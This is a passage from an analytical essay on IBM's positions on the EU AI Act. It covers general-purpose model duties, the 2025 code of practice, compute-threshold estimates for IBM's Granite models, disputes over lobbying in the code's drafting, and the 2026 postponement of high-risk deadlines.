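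Deployers often lack the information they need to identify a model's risks. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Stanford study which found that providers rarely disclosed enough about their models' data, computing resources and deployment. IBM's catalogue of AI risks, the *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), lists missing documentation of training data as a risk. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), IBM researchers Piorkowski, Hind and colleagues also acknowledged that practitioners had little guidance on which risks matter for a given use. Their work supports IBM's view that risk varies with use, but it suggests that many deployers were not ready to manage that risk alone.

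IBM's side answered that the seriousness of a risk can be judged only from how a model is used. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* contrasted summarizing a restaurant menu with summarizing a patient's symptoms, and warned against making developers "micromanage" what deployers do. This is a good reason not to treat every model as a medical device, but it leaves open who should repair a flaw in the model that affects both summaries. A law can give developers duties about the model and deployers duties about its use.

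Openness helps with part of the problem. Alessandro Curioni of IBM Research argued in *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone* (2024) that openness lets outside experts audit how AI is developed. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, the recruitment firm can run its own tests and retrain the model without asking permission. The firm could not tell from the weights what the model was trained on, so it would still depend on the developer for that information.

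A harder objection is that nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a supplier that hosts a model can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once. O'Brien quotes a 2023 US executive order warning that users could remove the safeguards from models released this way. IBM's appeal to context is weak here, because a recruitment firm can be expected to assess its use and keep records, but someone who wants to flood an election with false stories will do neither. But the danger also depends on what the model can do, and rules strict enough for the most capable models would be excessive for a small one that is only good at summarising menus.

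Gil's other argument for openness was that a few companies might otherwise control AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes the researchers David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who replied that AI depends on costly resources "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". Publishing weights lets more people use a model, but it does not give them the computers to train the next one. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), the two camps were converging by July 2024 on the view that open release was valuable and would last, though it carried risks.

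### The December agreement

In the political agreement of 8 December, negotiators kept the two tiers and rejected the three governments' plan to rely on codes of conduct alone. The law's new term, "general-purpose AI model", covers roughly what Parliament had called a foundation model. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content.

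Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and test their models, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke failures, and then assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. This final threshold was ten times lower than the presidency's figure of eight days earlier, 10^26.

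Engineers commonly estimate this number by multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, that gives about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the upper tier if its capabilities warrant that.

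The agreement exempts developers of open-source models from the technical documentation requirement and from the duty to inform companies that build on their models, if they publish the weights and information about the models' architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which provides some of the information that the weights do not. The negotiators accepted much of the case for openness for ordinary models, but gave no exemption to models with systemic risk, whose irreversible release could do the most harm.

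Much of this suited IBM. The duties for ordinary models mostly concern transparency and are far lighter than those in Parliament's Article 28b. Providers can use codes of practice to show they comply until harmonised standards are ready, which fits IBM's request for flexible approaches and its long-standing preference for standards. The law also has no licensing regime, and its open-source exemption gives the AI Alliance part of what it wanted.

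The agreement went against the principle IBM had defended since 2020, because the duties apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The presidency maintained that this was still "technology-neutral", but the trade associations disagreed. Kutterer thought it was hard to establish that the agreement broke with the risk-based approach. In slides from February 2024, IBM (2024) listed its own Granite alongside OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2 as foundation models, and set out the duties that come with supplying one. The negotiators also sorted models by capability, measured mainly by computing power, and did not adopt the distinction between business models that IBM had requested. A company that sells a closed model only to other businesses must write the same basic documentation as one that offers its model to the public through a chatbot.

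## The adopted law and the code of practice

IBM applauded the European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act on 13 March 2024, even though the law imposed duties on model suppliers. In a press release that day, Christina Montgomery commended the EU for "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and said the law's risk-based approach matched IBM's ethical practices (IBM, 2024). She also offered the company's help with compliance, including through watsonx.governance, a product that helps organisations prepare for AI rules. The release's only reservation was that "important work" remained to implement the Act successfully.

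The trade association CCIA Europe had been much harsher about the political agreement three months earlier. In *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), the association said the text "largely departs from the sensible risk-based approach" of the Commission's draft, because it put stringent duties on developers whose technology underlies many other systems. The association did welcome one change that IBM had also wanted, which lets developers show that a listed system is not high-risk. By February 2024, CCIA Europe (2024) was calling the governments' approval of the final wording an important step, though it still found many of the rules unclear.

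CCIA Europe's complaint is closer to IBM's principle than IBM's press release is. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a company gains little by attacking a law that Parliament has just passed. IBM also had a product to sell to those who would have to comply with the law.

IBM described the law to its customers in similar terms. In IBM's *The EU AI Act Is About to Hit the Books*, Montgomery and Jean-Marc Leclerc advised companies to list their AI applications, assess the risk of each and follow the technical standards once they were ready. They explained the four levels of risk and noted that generative AI "is not classified as high risk". That is correct, but the supplier of a generative model also has duties under the law, and the article mentions general-purpose models only in a list of forthcoming guidance.

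Padilla appears in none of these statements and seems to have made no public comment on the final text. He came closest in his parting interview with Axios in August 2024, the month the law came into force, when he called for international cooperation on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing without global regulation. The published excerpt does not mention the AI Act. Asked how a change of US administration would affect technology policy, he said IBM would make much the same points to different people.

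### IBM's agenda after Padilla

IBM's *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (September 2024) set out the company's requests for the EU's next five years. IBM wanted policymakers to make the Act work in practice before adding more rules. It asked the Commission and national authorities to both enforce the law and help companies comply with it, and it wanted AI companies "such as IBM" to be "closely associated" with the drafting of codes and guidelines.

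In the agenda, IBM also repeated its 2023 request that lawmakers distinguish between business models, and this time it gave a reason. It argued that companies that serve other businesses work under contracts and do not have unfettered access to their clients' data. This is a fair point about privacy, but it has little to do with the data a supplier used to train its model before it had any clients.

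IBM also joined the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative in which the European Commission invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations. In 2025, IBM signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, which matters more in practice because the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with binding duties.

### The code's three chapters

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code has three chapters, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

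| Chapter | What it offers | Providers it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A standard form for documenting a model | All providers of general-purpose models |
| Copyright | Practical ways to set up the copyright policy the Act requires | All providers of general-purpose models |
| Safety and security | Practices for managing systemic risks | Only providers of models with systemic risk |

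A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way. Signatories can also discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models.

Marcelin (2026) of the European Parliament's research service points out in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that only a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity. Signing the code does not, although signatories have the Commission's assurance that the code is adequate.

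IBM was among the code's first 26 signatories, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. An earlier version of the Commission's page lists 28 full signatories. A later version lists 21, with eight names removed and one added, and IBM is on both lists.

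IBM signed the code of practice, as did Microsoft, which Padilla had accused of regulatory capture in December 2023. Meta, IBM's partner in launching the AI Alliance, did not sign. These decisions are limited evidence of the companies' principles, because the Act's duties bind a provider whether or not it signs, and a company that dislikes a rule may still want the easiest way to comply with it.

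### Where IBM's Granite models fall

The safety and security chapter matters to IBM only if one of its models poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. IBM publishes enough about most of its recent models to estimate whether they exceed that threshold.

The estimate again multiplies a model's number of parameters by its number of training tokens and then by six, because training on one token takes roughly six operations per parameter. The computer performs about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition. It then performs about four more as it works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.

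The largest Granite 4.1 model has 30 billion parameters, and IBM trained the family on about 15 trillion tokens, according to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*. The model is dense, so it uses every parameter for every token. Training it took an estimated 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about 27% of the threshold.

Granite 4.0-H-Small is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. IBM says it has 32 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active for each token. The calculation uses 9 billion because the inactive parameters require no computation. The Decoder reports that the model was trained on 22 trillion tokens.

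| Model | Parameters used in the estimate | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, largest version | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 9 billion active | 22 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |

Even if one wrongly counted all 32 billion parameters of H-Small, it would reach only 42% of the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether the newer Granite 4.2 crosses the 10^25 threshold. Its largest version also has 30 billion parameters, but IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes several extra rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores on its answers, without saying how much computing they took. The Act counts this kind of training towards the threshold too. IBM also mentions a trillion tokens of synthetic code, but training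 a model of this size on them would use less than 2% of the threshold. If the rest of the initial training took about as much computing as Granite 4.1's, the reinforcement learning would have to use more than two and a half times that amount to reach the threshold. That seems unlikely, though only IBM has the figures.

On these estimates, the transparency and copyright chapters apply to IBM, but the safety and security chapter currently does not. It would apply if the Commission placed a Granite model in the upper tier because of its capabilities, or if IBM trained a much larger model. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Granite 4.1 was, would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, less than four times the size of IBM's largest.

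IBM may also have little to do in practice under the transparency chapter. It releases Granite under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the models. If IBM meets the other conditions of the Act's open-source exemption, it does not have to produce most of the documentation that the chapter covers. Its copyright duties remain, but IBM already had a commercial reason to take care with copyright. According to The Decoder, it promises unlimited compensation to customers who face intellectual property claims over content that Granite generates on its watsonx.ai platform.

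Legislators had refused to classify AI models by business model, but classifying them by computing power gave IBM a similar result, because its commercial strategy favours small models. Dave McCann, who runs IBM's consulting business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, advised European companies to train small models on their own data instead of relying on "one generic all-knowing giant" (*Why Europe can lead in trusted, industrialized AI*, 2026). A company that follows this strategy stays well below the computing threshold, so it does not have to argue that business suppliers deserve different rules.

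### The dispute over how the code was drafted

Before the experts had finished the code, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of weakening it. Their joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relied on interviews with insiders and on leaked lobbying papers. It found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the people chairing the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations were limited to larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an online platform and could react only with emojis. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

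The groups' best evidence that lobbying changed the text is that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that providers must assess to the optional ones, and the third draft moved it. That draft also softened several copyright measures, for example by replacing a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" against infringing output. This does not prove that the two companies caused the changes, but the match between their request and the draft is much closer than most of the similarities between IBM's 2021 requests and the final Act.

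The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had taken part "through the same channels". His account is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for model providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, quoted in the investigation, offered a better defence. He said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

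Brando Benifei, one of the members of Parliament who negotiated the Act, told the IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version, but that model providers had also "obtained important concessions".

The investigation mentions IBM once, in a passage about the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the drafting. One of them, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which had advertised itself as a key partner of IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. This connection is remote and is not evidence of what IBM asked for. IBM may have attended the workshops for model providers, but the report does not include the full list of invitees. But IBM had openly asked in its 2024 agenda for companies like itself to be closely involved in drafting codes, which is roughly the kind of access the campaigners objected to.

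The change on discrimination had little direct effect on Granite, because only models with systemic risk have to undergo that assessment. But if the recruitment firm built its ranking tool on one of those models instead, it would have to find more of the model's discrimination itself if the code required fewer tests for it.

### Enforcement and new deadlines

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but Verdict reports that enforcement begins one year later for new models and two years later for those already on the market. IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, so the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for that model and its successors since August 2026.

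The Commission has focused on other companies. In November 2026, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three research and campaign groups urge the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing they used. The Granite estimates also rest on IBM's own figures.

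While enforcement began for models, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that Parliament and the Council agreed on the simplification law on 7 May 2026 and that it came into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

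The recruitment firm thus has 16 more months to prepare its ranking tool. That gives it 40 months from the Act's entry into force, well beyond the 24 that IBM called too short in 2021. But the company that supplies the model got no such delay for its general duties. For now, the Act's rules bind IBM as a supplier of models before they bind the firm that uses a model to rank job applicants, which is almost the reverse of the order IBM had proposed.

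The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It fits IBM's approach fairly well, because it targets a specific harmful use and does not restrict other image generators.

IBM seems to have published no position of its own on the postponement. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that companies could not realistically comply while standards and guidance were missing and some countries were still setting up their authorities. Writing in March, while the proposal was before Parliament, McCann took no side. He wrote that European companies could turn compliance into an advantage, and that transparency makes AI "better and more reliable" if companies build it in properly.

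IBM has reasons to favor both a later deadline and a close one. More time helps its customers, and it helps IBM wherever the company sells a finished high-risk system under its own name. But a close deadline helps IBM sell its compliance software and advice.

### One standard so far

The late harmonised standards were one reason for the postponement. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the bodies missed both dates. Marcelin reports that the first standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points their providers to the code instead.

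This is awkward for IBM, which has long preferred standards. Jochen Friedrich, who works on standards at IBM, called standards and tools "Key for Compliance" in the slide deck *EU AI Act*, but they can't help companies comply until they exist. Legislators could have relied less on standards by writing more technical detail into the Act, but that detail might have become outdated before the law applied, and IBM would probably have objected to it.

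In its 2024 agenda, IBM proposed that the EU take a leading role in international standards bodies instead of encouraging new common technical specifications of its own. International standards fit Padilla's wish for consistent national rules, but meeting them does not automatically create a presumption of conformity with EU law, as meeting a harmonised European standard would. The Decoder reports that Granite 4.0 has accreditation under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but this does not give IBM that presumption.

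IBM also asked the EU not to exclude companies from European standards committees based on where they are headquartered, which would benefit IBM as an American company. Who writes the standards remains an open question. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Detailed standards reduce guesswork for companies, but they also move decisions about fundamental rights into technical committees that few people outside industry have time to attend.

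### Krishna on regulating uses

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, has continued to argue for regulating uses of AI, mostly when discussing American law. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), he said IBM wanted federal legislation and was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to halt state AI laws had failed. This is close to Padilla's concern with consistency, but about American states instead of countries. Asked which rules the federal government should impose, Krishna pointed to existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance, which he said could catch anyone who tried to "purposefully misuse AI".

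Laws against deliberate misuse would cover less than precision regulation. In 2020, IBM wanted companies to assess their systems, test them for bias and keep records before anyone was harmed. Such laws would not require a recruitment firm to check whether its tool ranks women lower, because the firm does not intend that result. Anti-discrimination law might give a rejected applicant a remedy, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Krishna was answering a broad question in a short interview, so his answer may not reflect a change in IBM's policy.

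In May 2026 he was closer to the original argument. He said in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* that banking regulators had never treated AI as a different technology and "were always going to regulate the use case of it". He said the same of healthcare and telecoms.

In the same interview, however, Krishna accepted that the US government could review AI models for national security risks, provided it reached a judgment "within a few days or a few weeks" and did not become a "bloated bureaucracy". The following month, Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026) reported that he supported a White House order on AI. Security reviews are much narrower than the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, and he did not propose extending them to other risks. But they examine the model itself, regardless of how a bank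 or a recruitment firm later uses it.
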